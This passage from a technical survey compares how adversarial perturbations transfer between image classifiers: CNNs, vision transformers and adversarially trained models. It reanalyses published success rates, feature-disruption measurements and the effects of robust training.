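LoRA, which keeps the original weights and trains small additional matrices in the attention layers, gave almost no protection. Full fine-tuning, which changes every weight, removed most of the effect of both attacks. The label-free attack held up less well under full fine-tuning than the task-specific one, by about 10 points on MAE and 9 on MSN. One would expect the opposite if disrupting general features made an attack more durable.

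In the captioning experiment by Ganeshan and colleagues, by contrast, the attack remained almost fully effective after long fine-tuning. The low learning rate may have kept the features close to their original form. An attack on many layers may also survive changes that defeat an attack on the final features. Either way, a product built on a public model's weights does not necessarily inherit that model's vulnerability.

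*Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self supervised Vision Transformer Features* (2025) trains a generator to disrupt the features of a DINO model and an MAE model jointly. The researchers claim that its perturbations fool CNNs, transformers and MLPs. Training against two differently trained models should discourage perturbations that affect only one of them, which could explain why this attack transfers when attacks on a single foundation model rarely do.

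The claim contrasts with results from earlier generators trained on a ResNet's middle layers, which fooled conventional CNNs far more often than transformers. If the claim holds up, generators are not inherently weak against transformers. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture, because the switch from a ResNet to self-supervised transformers also meant using source models trained without labels, and two of them instead of one.

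### Do attacks cross more easily in one direction?

Researchers disagree about whether attacks transfer better from transformers to CNNs or from CNNs to transformers. Mahmood and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples do not readily transfer between the two families. *On Improving Adversarial Transferability of Vision Transformers*, however, reports much higher fooling rates on both families when attacks computed on transformers combine self-ensemble with refined tokens.

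Judging by raw success rates, attacks seem to transfer better from transformers to convolutional networks than in the other direction. In Gao and colleagues' tests, the label-based momentum attack MI-FGSM computed on ViT-L fooled ResNet-50 on 35.0% of images and ResNet-101 on 24.2%. In the opening example, the basic attack computed on ResNet-50 fooled a transformer on only 7.5% of images at the same budget.

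But most of this difference may come from the target models. SAGA, the ineffective reference attack above, fooled the two ResNets on 24.8% and 18.2% of images from the same source. Subtracting those rates leaves only about 10 and 6 points of MI-FGSM's success. In the other direction, Benz and colleagues' ResNet-50 attack had corrected success rates of roughly 9% on ViT-B and 3% on ViT-L. By these figures, ordinary label-based attacks transfer poorly in both directions, with at most a small advantage for transformer sources. MI-FGSM's momentum could explain that advantage, since Benz and colleagues used a simpler search.

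The choice of target model within each family can matter more than the direction of transfer between families. *On Improving Adversarial Transferability of Vision Transformers* includes a single-step attack computed on the convolutional network VGG-19, again with a budget of 16. The attack fooled ViT-L on 13% of images, the much smaller transformers ViT-S and T2T-7 on 25% and 30%, and four CNNs on 23% to 34%. A study could therefore conclude that CNN attacks transfer easily to transformers, or that they don't, depending on the size of the transformers it tested.

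For label-free attacks, the available results suggest that transformers are the weaker source. From transformer sources, the feature diversity attack exceeds the SAGA reference on ResNets by 13 to 25 points. In TA-Bench, the Feature Disruptive Attack from a ResNet-50 averaged at least 73% on the transformers and the Mixer at the same budget. However, TA-Bench used an augmented search, while Gao and colleagues used 30 plain steps for the feature diversity attack. Running their attack with the same augmented search would show whether transformers are the weaker source.

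## Experiments that change the source model

When an attack from a convolutional network fails on a transformer, its perturbations must change the image in the wrong direction, because much smaller perturbations can succeed. Benz and colleagues computed perturbations directly on two vision transformers, and a budget of 1 was enough to make them misclassify 97.5% and 95.8% of images. Perturbations from a ResNet-50 mostly fail on the same transformers even with a budget of 16.

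Researchers have suggested several reasons for this. Convolutional filters cover only small regions, so the perturbation may lack long-range structure that matters to a transformer. CNNs may rely more on fine detail (high spatial frequencies). The families may differ mainly in their training recipes and data. The search may also overfit to quirks of the source network that other models don't share. Each explanation implies a different way to improve the source, so changing the source while keeping the targets fixed can help distinguish them.

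### Shuffling a ResNet's feature maps

Wu and Luo (2025), in *Enabling Heterogeneous Adversarial Transferability via Feature Permutation Attacks*, start from the idea that CNNs pay too little attention to distant parts of an image. Their attack moves values around inside the source network's feature maps while the search runs. Before a chosen layer with C channels, it replaces channel Xₖ with

P(Xₖ) = πXₖ if k ≤ γC, and P(Xₖ) = Xₖ otherwise

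Here π rearranges the positions within a channel, and γ sets the share of channels that can change. The rearrangement happens with probability p at each step. The random version shuffles all the positions, while the neighbour version swaps each value with one of the four next to it. The attack still raises the ordinary classification loss, so it needs the correct label.

Wu and Luo computed their perturbations on a ResNet-50 in 50 steps with a budget of 8, and tested them on 14 other ImageNet classifiers. The table gives success rates in percent. The averages are recalculated from the 14 individual rates because the paper's average column doesn't match them. DIM transforms the input at random, and LinBP simplifies the gradient computation inside the source model.

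| Attack | Seven CNNs | Four transformers | Three MLP models | All 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain iterative attack | 34.3 | 4.3 | 7.9 | 20.1 |
| With momentum | 44.2 | 6.8 | 11.3 | 26.5 |
| DIM | 55.4 | 11.0 | 15.3 | 34.1 |
| LinBP | 55.4 | 11.1 | 14.9 | 34.0 |
| Plain attack, random shuffle | 50.1 | 16.1 | 19.0 | 33.7 |
| Plain attack, neighbour swap | 60.4 | 25.5 | 30.8 | 44.1 |

The neighbour version is clearly the best attack here. Adding momentum raises its success rate only slightly, to 28.6% on transformers and 33.9% on MLP models. DIM and LinBP are slightly ahead of the random version overall, although Wu and Luo claim from their average column that it beats every earlier method. The random version is weaker than both on CNNs but stronger than both on transformers and MLP models, so shuffling must do something more specific than strengthen the attack in general.

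The odds of success follow the same pattern. Under the plain attack, they are about 12 times higher on the CNNs than on the transformers. Random shuffling reduces this ratio to about 5 and neighbour swapping to 4, but the feature attacks that Li and colleagues tested did not reduce it.

Wu and Luo credit long-range links, which they say make the ResNet behave more like a transformer or an MLP. This is hard to believe for the neighbour version, in which a filter still draws on only a small region of the image. In the early layers of a ResNet-50, adjacent positions in a feature map are about four to eight pixels apart in a 224-pixel-wide image. A three-by-three filter normally covers positions up to one step away, and after a swap it can receive values from two steps away.

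The random version brings distant positions together, but it works less well than the neighbour version. Wu and Luo tested the two under different conditions, applying the random version after the fifth convolutional block to an average of 6% of channels, and the neighbour version after the second block to about 30%. Their further tests also favour the neighbour version, however. It worked at every setting they tried, while the random version worked well only when it changed a small share of channels. They suggest that random shuffling destroys the structure of the features. That is plausible, but the neighbour version creates hardly any long-range links, so such links can explain little of its success.

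Regularisation is a likelier explanation. The rearrangement changes from step to step, so the search can't rely on the exact relative positions of features. Averaged over many steps, swapping neighbours resembles a slight blur of the feature map. The random shifts in TA-Bench's augmented search have a similar effect on the input, and that search also transferred well to transformers. Wu and Luo compare the changing rearrangements to an ensemble of models, but only to explain transfer to other CNNs.

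The paper doesn't report two useful controls: adding noise of the same size to the feature maps without moving anything, and measuring whether the shuffled ResNet's features resemble a transformer's. For now, the results suggest that CNN perturbations fail partly because they depend on precise local arrangements of features. This is partly consistent with the receptive-field explanation, but it would attribute the failure more to the patterns' precision than to their short range.

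### Slightly robust convolutional sources

In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) kept the source model's architecture fixed and varied its training. All the sources were ResNet-50s, adversarially trained against perturbations of different sizes. Size was measured as the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, with pixel values normally scaled from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over a 224-by-224 colour image, a perturbation of length 0.1 changes each value by only about 0.07 on the 0 to 255 scale, and one of length 1 changes each value by about 0.7, so networks trained at these levels are fairly described as "slightly robust".

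The attacks were targeted, so they succeeded only if the target model predicted a wrong class chosen in advance. Springer and colleagues gave each of 1,000 images a random target class and ran 300 steps with a budget of 16, using momentum, random input transformations and gradient smoothing. The table gives success rates in percent for the loss that worked best with an ordinary source model. This loss directly raises the chosen class's score. With 1,000 classes, chance is about 0.1%.

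| Training perturbation for the ResNet-50 source | Eight CNNs, average | ViT-B | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.2 | 3.9 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 72.6 | 33.4 | 11.2 |
| 1 | 57.4 | 36.0 | 26.7 |

Attacks built on the ResNet succeed about nine times as often against ViT-B when the ResNet has been trained against barely visible perturbations. CLIP, a transformer trained to match images with captions, never learned ImageNet's classification task, but its failure rate still rises from almost nothing to more than a quarter. Springer and colleagues also found substantially higher success rates against LeViT and CCT, two transformers that use some convolution, but they report these only as curves.

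This is strong evidence against a simple architectural barrier. The slightly robust sources have the same filters and small receptive fields as the ordinary ResNet-50, and all were trained on ImageNet. If convolution confined perturbations to patterns that only CNNs respond to, a change in training shouldn't have helped this much. The gap in odds between the eight CNNs and ViT-B falls from about 19-fold with the ordinary source to 5-fold at level 0.1 and 2.4-fold at level 1.

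A convolutional network can evidently learn features that transfer to a transformer. Adversarial training may well make a ResNet respond to the same things as a transformer, while the two families still differ under ordinary training. In that case, the difference lies in the features that the networks happen to learn.

The random transformations and smoothing in the search can't fully explain the improvement either, because the ordinary source had them too and reached only 3.9% on ViT-B. The success rate on ViT-B also rose with an ordinary classification loss, from 0.8% to 29.9% at level 1, so the result doesn't depend on one choice of loss. However, it comes from a single source architecture, because Springer and colleagues used ready-made robust models.

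### Measuring the damage inside the target

A success rate shows whether the target's answer changed, but not how far its features moved. Springer and colleagues measured the features directly, using an attack that needs no label. They chose a starting image y and a second image x, then perturbed y so that its features in the source network resembled those of x:

minimise ‖F(y + δ) − F(x)‖₂ subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

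F is the source's penultimate layer, just before the class scores. The loss uses only activations, so this is a task-agnostic feature attack, although it moves an image's features towards those of another image instead of simply away from the clean ones. The researchers made 9,900 perturbed images for each source. They measured the cosine similarity between each perturbed image's features and those of the image it imitated, using the penultimate layer of each target. The columns below show the level of adversarial training used for the source.

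| Target | None | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.333 | 0.528 | 0.520 | 0.486 | 0.333 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.085 | 0.237 | 0.226 | 0.202 | 0.074 |
| ViT-B | 0.066 | 0.195 | 0.206 | 0.203 | 0.086 |
| LeViT | 0.051 | 0.165 | 0.176 | 0.176 | 0.070 |
| CLIP | 0.529 | 0.585 | 0.606 | 0.613 | 0.566 |

The absolute values are not comparable between targets, because some networks produce similar features even for unrelated images. This probably explains CLIP's 0.529, but the table has no baseline for unperturbed images. The changes along each row are more informative. On ViT-B, the similarity rises by 0.14 between the ordinary source and level 0.5, a modest movement towards the imitated image.

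EfficientNet-B4 is a CNN, but its row looks much like those of ViT-B and LeViT, so weak transfer of features from an ordinary ResNet is not unique to transformers. This agrees with the tests that used convolutional source models, in which ConvNeXt and the larger Big Transfer model were also resistant.

Making the source model more robust helps only up to a point. At level 5, the similarity on ViT-B falls almost to its starting value. Springer and colleagues suggest that very robust networks ignore many of the fragile features that ordinary targets still depend on, so attacks on these networks don't alter those features. They also found that transfer to CNNs peaks at levels between about 0.1 and 0.5, and transfer to transformers between 0.5 and 1. Perhaps transformers depend somewhat less on the most fragile features than CNNs do.

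These measurements cover one layer of each target. Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions*, followed perturbations through many layers, but only in three CNNs: DenseNet-121, VGG-19 and ResNet-50. At each chosen layer l, they trained small networks to estimate the probability that the features came from an image of a given class c. They then defined the disruption caused by a targeted attack as

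disruption = p(c | Fₗ(x′)) − p(c | Fₗ(x))

where c is the class the attacker wants. If a layer's features looked 5% like a fire engine before the attack and 65% afterwards, the disruption at that layer is 60 percentage points.

A targeted momentum attack on the source model's output disrupted the source's last layers most, but not necessarily the target's last layers. The group's own attack pushes the features of one layer towards the chosen class and away from their clean values. This label-guided attack is also abbreviated FDA, but it is a different method from the Feature Disruptive Attack. When it used the best middle layer, it caused high disruption throughout both networks. With ResNet-50 as the source and DenseNet-121 as the target, it made the target predict the chosen class on 24.3% of images, compared with 2.9% for the momentum attack.

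The best layer depended on the source model and hardly at all on the target model. Perturbations from the earliest layers tested disrupted early layers most and seldom produced the chosen class. They still caused many errors, presumably because later layers amplified the disruption without steering it towards any class. This result is relevant to label-free attacks, which only need to cause errors.

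How well a network works as a source also seems to depend on the loss. Perturbations from VGG-19 caused at most about 40 points of disruption in any layer of another network, compared with up to about 80 from the other two sources. Yet VGG-16, a closely related network, was often the best source for dispersion reduction. A network can be a poor source of perturbations that imitate a class and still be a good source of perturbations that degrade other networks' features.

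Inkawhich and colleagues also tested a label-free attack that drops the class term and only maximises the relative feature distance. It was narrowly the strongest of their untargeted attacks when transferring from DenseNet-121 to VGG-19, though its success varied more between the two source models they tried. Labels added little in that case, but both networks were convolutional.

*Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers* (2025) gives a comparable picture of how damage spreads with depth in a transformer. It ranks neurons by the product of their activation and gradient, then counts those in the top 2% for the attacked image but not for the clean one. Few neurons qualify in layers 0 to 2. The share grows through the middle layers, peaks at 60% to 70% in the late ones, and drops sharply at the end. The blocks that process each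 token separately are the most affected.

The damage in this transformer thus starts small and grows with depth. A perturbation from a ResNet might fail because it never disturbs the early layers, or because later layers don't amplify the disturbance. To find out which, one would have to compare how perturbations from a ResNet and from a transformer affect each layer of the same target.

### High and low frequencies

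Benz and colleagues tested the frequency explanation by filtering clean images. CNNs lost accuracy fastest when the filter removed fine detail, and transformers when it removed coarse structure. If perturbations from a CNN consist mostly of fine detail, this difference could explain why they have little effect on a transformer.

MLP-Mixers are a problem for this account because they responded to the filters more like CNNs than like transformers. If frequency decided which attacks transfer, attacks from a ResNet should fool Mixers nearly as often as they fool CNNs, but the earlier ResNet-50 results showed that they don't. Mixers are closer to transformers in what fools them. Attacks from the transformer ViT-B turn about 41% of Mixer-B's correct answers into wrong ones, more than twice as many as attacks from ResNet-50 do.

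*TESSER* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2025) changed the frequencies in the attack itself. Its label-based attack on transformers blurs the image slightly before each gradient computation and rescales the gradients token by token. In the examples analysed, the blur reduced the share of high-frequency energy in the perturbation from about 52–55% to 45–47%. The paper also varied the blur's strength (its standard deviation, σ). With its three-by-three filter, the central pixel has about 62% of the weight at σ = 0.5 and 27% at σ = 0.8. The table gives average success rates in percent with a budget of 16.

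| Source | Transformers, σ = 0.5 | Transformers, σ = 0.8 | CNNs, σ = 0.5 | CNNs, σ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 83.2 | 81.2 | 58.8 | 61.8 |
| PiT-B | 90.3 | 90.0 | 80.9 | 83.5 |
| CaiT-S | 94.8 | 93.8 | 68.1 | 73.6 |
| Visformer-S | 75.9 | 83.3 | 76.8 | 81.2 |

More blur raises attack success on CNNs by 3 to 5 points. On transformers, it lowers success slightly with three source models and raises it by 7 points with Visformer-S. These effects are modest, but they come from comparing weaker and stronger blurs, so they don't measure the full effect of blurring.

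With three of the four sources, smoothing the perturbation made it more effective against CNNs and less effective against transformers, the reverse of what we would expect if CNNs depend on fine detail and transformers on coarse structure. The result fits better with the idea that a perturbation's finest detail is specific to the source model, whatever its architecture, so that smoothing removes the part least likely to transfer. Guesmi and Shafique give much the same reason for using the blur. But all four sources are transformers, and the experiment could turn out differently with a ResNet as the source.

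Blurring the input also blurs the gradient that reaches the original pixels, which, as in TI-DIM, makes the perturbation less sensitive to shifts. The experiment therefore can't show whether perturbations transfer better because they are low-frequency or because they tolerate small shifts. Neighbour swapping inside a ResNet has the same ambiguity.

### Training data, training recipe and overfitting

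If networks share vulnerable features because they learned from the same photographs, separating their training data should greatly reduce transfer. Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2020) tested this on CNNs in *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy to Improve Standard and Strict Blackbox Attack Transferability*. They divided part of ImageNet into two sets of 15 broad classes each. Ten class names appear in both sets, but the sets share no images. The "bird" class, for example, contains jays and magpies in one set and robins and chickadees in the other.

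One experiment used a label-guided attack on five layers and the output of a ResNet-50 to fool a DenseNet-121 trained on the second set of photographs. When the ResNet was trained on the same set, the DenseNet misclassified 81.8% of attacked images and predicted the chosen class on 78.5%. When the ResNet was trained on the other set, the rates were 77.0% and 63.1%. Training both models on the same photographs helped the attack produce the chosen class but made little difference to the error rate.

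A ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet was a worse source, even though its training data included every photograph used to train the DenseNet. No variant of the attack computed on it caused errors on more than 59.2% of images. The ResNet-50 was trained to separate 1,000 narrow classes, so the similarity of the training tasks apparently mattered more than the overlap in photographs. This is some evidence against features being independent of the task, although all of these attacks used class information. CLIP's vulnerability to attacks computed on slightly robust ResNets is evidence for independence, since CLIP's training task was very different.

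The evidence for the training recipe as a cause is much stronger. Adversarial training changed a ResNet-50's attack success against ViT-B more than any change of data in these experiments changed transfer between CNNs. But knowing how the features arose doesn't explain what is wrong with those of an ordinary ResNet.

Overfitting to the source is part of that answer. If it occurs, an attack on the output should disturb the source far more than the target, and almost any change that stops the search from relying on exact details should help. The disruption measurements fit the first prediction well. In the later study by Inkawhich and colleagues, a momentum attack on ResNet-50 strongly disrupted that network's last few layers but did very little to any layer of DenseNet-121. The results for neighbour swapping, blurring and random input transformations all fit the second prediction.

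Ordinary attacks from a ResNet fail much more often on transformers than on most CNNs. Overfitting to one network can't explain this by itself, because it would make an attack fail equally on every other network, so some of the quirks an attack overfits to must be common to a family. The same study found direct signs of this when the researchers computed a momentum attack on several CNNs at once. Adding another network usually helped, but the large increases came when the new network belonged to the target's family. Success against VGG-16 rose sharply when they added VGG-19, and success against ResNet-50 rose most when they added ResNet-101 and ResNet-34.

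The explanation that fits best is that an ordinary CNN learns many fragile features, some peculiar to it and some shared with similarly built and trained networks, and a plain search exploits whichever are easiest to change. On this account, slight adversarial training makes the most fragile features less useful to the source model, so the search has to change sturdier ones that transformers also use. Architecture still matters, because it influences which fragile features a network learns. Even the best source model in these experiments produced attacks that were more successful against CNNs than against ViT-B.

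For label-free attacks, the evidence for this account comes mainly from the feature-matching test by Springer and colleagues, in which attacks made on a slightly robust source model moved a transformer's features further than attacks made on an ordinary one. The account predicts that dispersion reduction and the Feature Disruptive Attack would also transfer better to transformers from a slightly robust ResNet than from an ordinary one, even with the plain searches used in the original cross-task demonstrations.

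## Tests on adversarially trained models

Developers use adversarial training mainly to protect a model, although slight adversarial training also makes a ResNet a better source of attacks. Papers on feature attacks often report success against "robust" targets. That label covers two kinds of model, one much more resistant to attack than the other, and many of the published successes are against the less resistant kind.

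### Single-step and multi-step training

In adversarial training, the developer looks for weights θ that keep the loss low on attacked images:

minimise over θ the average of L(f(x + δ), y)

Some attack computes the perturbation δ anew for each image during training. The cheapest choice is a single step that uses the whole budget:

δ = ε · sign(∇L)

Here ∇L is the slope of the loss at the clean image with respect to each pixel value. Every pixel value moves by ε in the direction that appears to raise the loss. Papers usually mark Inception models trained this way with "adv".

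A network can learn to defeat this attack without becoming robust. In an invented example, the loss is 1.0 at the clean image. In one direction, it rises to 1.2 after a change of 1, then falls to 0.5 after a change of 8. In the opposite direction, it dips and then climbs to 6. The slope at the clean image points in the first direction, so a single step of 8 ends at a loss of 0.5 and appears harmless, although a change in the opposite direction can still raise the loss to 6.

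This is called gradient masking. An iterative attack with a random starting point can get past it. An attack computed on another network can too, because the slope there is not misleading in the same way.

Ensemble adversarial training, marked "ens", partly fixes the problem by training on single-step perturbations computed on other networks. Distortions in the trained network's own gradient don't weaken these perturbations, but they are still not the most damaging ones possible near each image.

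Multi-step training, often called PGD training, approximates the worst case by running an iterative search on the current network throughout training:

minimise over θ the average of [ max L(f(x + δ), y) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε ]

The search adds a lot of computation to training. Naseer and colleagues report 52 hours on 128 GPUs for a ResNet-152 with feature denoising, which combines multi-step adversarial training with denoising layers inside the network. This network's accuracy on clean ImageNet images was 65.3%, compared with 78.3% for an ordinary ResNet-152. Under a ten-step white-box attack with a budget of 16, its accuracy was 55.7%, while the ordinary network's was 0.7%. The attack targeted a randomly chosen wrong class, which is easier to resist than an attack that accepts any error.

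An attack may therefore defeat an "adv" or "ens" model only because its perturbations differ from those used to train the model. It could still fail on a multi-step model, whose training has made its loss much less sensitive to small input changes in general.

### Errors the attack did not cause

Adversarially trained models misclassify more clean images than normally trained models do, and counting those mistakes as successful attacks inflates the success rate. Suppose a model correctly classifies 640 of 1,000 clean images, and 600 of them under attack. Counting every misclassified image as a success would give a success rate of 40%. But the model had already misclassified 360 images, so the attack added only 40 errors, or 4 percentage points.

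If a₀ is the accuracy on clean images and a is the accuracy under attack, the corrected success rate is

(a₀ − a) / a₀

This gives 40/640, or 6.3%, if no wrong answer becomes right under attack. If ten wrong answers became right, the attack must have made 50 correct answers wrong, rather than 40.

The correction can change the conclusion of a comparison. Suppose the same attack lowers an ordinary network's accuracy from 76% to 36%. The raw error rates are 64% for the ordinary network and 40% for the robust one, which makes adversarial training look only moderately useful. The corrected success rates are 53% and 6.3%, which indicate a much larger benefit.

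The fooling rate can overstate an attack's success because it counts every change of label, including changes from one wrong label to another. If 90 of the 360 images that the robust target already misclassified received a different wrong label, the fooling rate would be 13%, about twice the corrected success rate.

These errors also matter with real models. The feature-denoising ResNet-152 misclassified 44.3% of images under attack, but the attack caused only 9.6 percentage points of that. The adversarially trained target in Wang and colleagues' benchmark is probably another example.

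### The Feature Disruptive Attack with full access

Ganeshan and colleagues tested their label-free attack on several adversarially trained ImageNet models, all in white-box settings. The table gives fooling rates in percent. The three comparison attacks work on the class scores. PGD lowers the predicted class's probability, the margin version narrows its lead over the next class, and the last version pushes the prediction towards the least likely class.

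| Target | Budget | Feature Disruptive Attack | PGD | PGD, margin | PGD, least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 (adv) | 8 | 99.7 | 97.9 | 97.7 | 80.6 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 (adv) | 8 | 99.7 | 91.3 | 89.7 | 61.7 |
| Logit-pairing model | 8 | 80.0 | 85.0 | 87.2 | 51.1 |
| Logit-pairing model | 16 | 94.3 | 97.0 | 98.3 | 64.6 |

The table omits two ensemble-trained models, Inception-v3 and Inception-ResNet-v2. Their rows in the preprint contain the same 12 values, including a 100% fooling rate for the Feature Disruptive Attack. Two different networks are very unlikely to match to the second decimal place on every measure, so at least one row is probably a copying error.

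Single-step training gave Inception-v3 almost no protection. Even the ordinary PGD attack changed 97.9% of its answers in five steps. The Feature Disruptive Attack's near-perfect score is therefore better evidence that the defence is weak than that label-free attacks are strong.

The logit-pairing model is a harder test. Its adversarial training adds a penalty when the class scores for a clean image and its attacked version differ. At a budget of 8, the Feature Disruptive Attack changed 80.0% of the model's answers, fewer than the two strongest comparison attacks did. The model is still not very robust, since those two attacks changed nearly every answer at a budget of 16.

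The label-free attack changed fewer answers on this model, but the new labels tended to be ones the model had ranked much lower before the attack. Ganeshan and colleagues recorded these original ranks. At a budget of 8, the average was 119 for their label-free attack, 22 for PGD and 11 for the margin version. PGD therefore tended to replace the original label with one that had already ranked fairly high.

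The attacker could disrupt whatever features adversarial training had produced, even if no other network shared them. These figures therefore don't measure how a perturbation computed on an ordinary network would affect a defended one.

### Transfer to single-step and ensemble-trained models

Naseer and colleagues computed the feature-distance attack on an ordinary VGG-16 with a budget of 16 and tested whether it transferred to ordinary and adversarially trained Inception networks. The table gives the success rates in percent, corrected using the accuracy they report on clean images.

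| Target | Training | Clean accuracy | Feature distance (no label) | DIM | MI-FGSM | Basic iterative attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | Ordinary | 95.3 | 94.4 | 84.6 | 78.6 | 27.4 |
| Inception-v3 | Single-step | 95.1 | 72.8 | 62.4 | 54.8 | 12.2 |
| Inception-v3 | Ensemble | 93.9 | 57.2 | 66.1 | 55.3 | 10.6 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | Ordinary | 100.0 | 85.9 | 78.5 | 73.2 | 14.4 |
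| Inception-ResNet-v2 | Ensemble | 97.8 | 40.7 | 45.1 | 36.6 | 5.8 |

The correction is small here because all five targets classify nearly every clean test image correctly.

The label-free attack clearly transfers to these defended models. It is the strongest of the four attacks on the single-step model, but DIM, which needs a label, is stronger on both ensemble-trained models. Naseer and colleagues write that MI-FGSM is also slightly stronger than their attack on the ensemble-trained models, but in their own figures with VGG-16 as the source, their attack is stronger.

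Adversarial training weakened the label-free feature-distance attack more than it weakened DIM. It divided the feature-distance attack's odds of success by 6 to 13, depending on the target, and DIM's by 3 to 4. One possible reason is that ensemble training removes some of the fragile features that are easiest to disrupt in VGG-16. Another is that DIM's random resizing makes its perturbations less dependent on such features.

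The feature-distance attack ran for up to 100 steps, and the iterative label-based attacks ran for only 10. The difference probably matters less here than in the dispersion reduction tests, because Naseer and colleagues found that MI-FGSM and DIM reached nearly their full strength against an ordinary Inception-v3 within 10 steps.

The success rate counts only changes to the top label, so it may understate the attack's damage. On the single-step model, the correct class stayed among the top five classes for 43.2% of images under the feature-distance attack, compared with 65.8% under DIM. On the ensemble-trained models, the difference was only 2 to 5 percentage points.

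How well a label-free attack transfers to these models depends on which layer it targets. Naseer and colleagues compared their feature-distance attack, which changes the source model's middle-layer features, with feature scattering, which also uses no label but changes the source's final scores. Feature scattering left the single-step model with 72.2% accuracy and the ensemble-trained Inception-ResNet-v2 with 88.6%, while the feature-distance attack left them with 25.9% and 58.0%.

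### The budget mismatch

Developers commonly train robust ImageNet models against budgets of 4 or 8, but many feature attacks use 16. A model can be robust at the budget it was trained for and fail at a larger one, so a successful attack at 16 doesn't mean the training failed.

The effect is easiest to see if the model's response to small changes is roughly linear. Let m be the margin, the lead of the correct class's score over the next highest. Let S be the amount the margin falls, per unit of budget, when every pixel value moves in the worst direction. A transferred perturbation achieves only a fraction ρ of the worst possible fall, so the attack succeeds if

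ρ · ε · S > m

In an invented example, an ordinary network and a robust one both have a margin of 10. The ordinary network has S = 15, so a white-box attack (ρ = 1) with a budget of 1 changes its answer. The robust network has S = 1.5. At a budget of 4, its margin can fall by at most 6, so the answer is safe. At a budget of 8, a white-box attack lowers the margin by 12 and succeeds.

| Attack | Budget | Fall in ordinary network's margin | Fall in robust network's margin |
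|---|---|---|---|
| White-box, ρ = 1 | 4 | 60 | 6 |
| White-box, ρ = 1 | 8 | 120 | 12 |
| Transferred, ρ = 0.1 | 8 | 12 | 1.2 |
| Transferred, ρ = 0.1 | 16 | 24 | 2.4 |

The transferred perturbation is equally well aimed at both networks, but it fools only the ordinary one. Fooling the robust network at a budget of 16 would require a ρ of more than 0.42. Real networks aren't linear, especially over changes as large as 16, but the example shows why a failed transfer does not prove that two models lack common features.

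Results from Naseer and colleagues also show how much the budget matters. They trained the CDA generator against an ordinary Inception-v3 and tested it on the ensemble-trained Inception-ResNet-v2. The target's accuracy fell from 97.8% to 83.0% with a budget of 8, and to 30.9% with a budget of 16. When the generator was trained on comics, accuracy fell to 94.0% and 56.6%, so a test at a budget of 8 alone would make the target look almost immune to that generator. The feature-distance results, which all used a budget of 16, probably depend on the budget in the same way, although CDA isn't a mid-layer feature attack.

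### Transfer to multi-step-trained models

In a stricter test in TA-Bench, Li and colleagues attacked robust versions of ConvNeXt-B, Swin-B and ViT-B. The ViT-B uses convolutional layers instead of the usual step that cuts the image into patches. All three models keep high accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong white-box attacks, and are much more robust than the "adv" and "ens" models.

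The table compares these models with 15 ordinary classifiers (7 CNNs and 8 vision transformers) that the benchmark's designers had not used to tune the attacks. The source was an ordinary ResNet-50, and the budget was 8. The augmented search adds momentum and random changes to the image. The figures are average error rates in percent, not corrected for clean errors.

| Loss | Needs a label | Plain search, ordinary targets | Plain search, robust targets | Augmented search, ordinary targets | Augmented search, robust targets |
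|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification loss | Yes | 10.1 | 4.4 | 47.6 | 5.8 |
| Feature distance | No | 16.6 | 4.6 | 39.2 | 4.9 |
| Feature Disruptive Attack | No | 13.6 | 5.0 | 45.0 | 5.3 |
| FIA | Yes | 26.0 | 5.2 | 46.4 | 5.9 |
| NAA | Yes | 25.5 | 5.2 | 46.1 | 5.9 |

The augmented search raises the Feature Disruptive Attack's error rate from 13.6% to 45.0% on the ordinary targets, but by only 0.3 percentage points on the robust ones. The label-guided attacks do only slightly better, if at all, against the robust targets.

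Even the 5.3% overstates the Feature Disruptive Attack's effect. Li and colleagues don't report the robust models' accuracy on clean images, but the lowest error rate in any of their tests on these models is 2.8%. If the models make about that many errors without an attack, the attack added only about 2.5 percentage points to the error rate.

The test images also favour the defender. All ten of the benchmark's main classifiers label them correctly, so they are easy images, probably with large margins. The robust models would make more errors on a random sample of ImageNet, both with and without an attack.

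Changing the source to another ordinary network did not help the label-free attacks. With the augmented search, ResNet-50 was the best of ten sources for both label-free attacks, and the Feature Disruptive Attack computed on ViT-B caused an error rate of only 3.4%. The strongest attack from any ordinary source used labels and was computed on the transformer DeiT-B, with an error rate of 8.0%. A label-based attack computed on an adversarially trained ResNet-50 raised this to 13.6%.

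These results suggest caution about claims that an attack defeats "robustly trained" CNNs. In *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2021) combined the label-based Pay No Attention attack with a method that perturbs a random subset of patches at each step. They report average gains over earlier attacks of 27.7% on ordinary CNNs and 23.5% on three robustly trained ones.

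In TA-Bench, Pay No Attention computed on four transformers produced error rates of only 5.6% to 6.8% on the robust models, even with the augmented search. Wei and colleagues therefore probably attacked CNNs of the weaker kind, although their larger perturbation budget of 16 could also explain part of the difference.

### Robust targets that are convolutional

An adversarially trained ConvNeXt in TA-Bench correctly classified at least 84.1% of the images perturbed by the Feature Disruptive Attack using a ResNet. TA-Bench reports only the average error rate for its three robust models, which was 5.3% for this attack. The three error rates therefore add up to 15.9%, so ConvNeXt's error rate was at most 15.9%, even if the other two models made no errors. This suggests that a convolutional architecture alone does not make a network vulnerable to perturbations from a ResNet.

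Li and colleagues ran SGM, a label-based attack that relies more heavily on gradients through a network's shortcut connections, on ResNet-50 with the augmented search and a budget of 8. It fooled the ordinary ConvNeXt-B on 71.5% of images. The three robust models had an average error rate of 6.2% under the same attack, so the robust ConvNeXt-B's error rate was at most three times that average, or 18.6%. The two ConvNeXt-B models have the same basic design, so the difference must come mainly from training.

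In the perturbation-decay study, Li and colleagues computed label-based attacks on an ordinary ResNet-50 with a budget of 8 and tested them on four models from different families, all described as robust. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Attack | Inception-v3 | EfficientNet-B0 | ResNet-50 | DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 11.7 | 10.9 | 9.1 | 10.6 |
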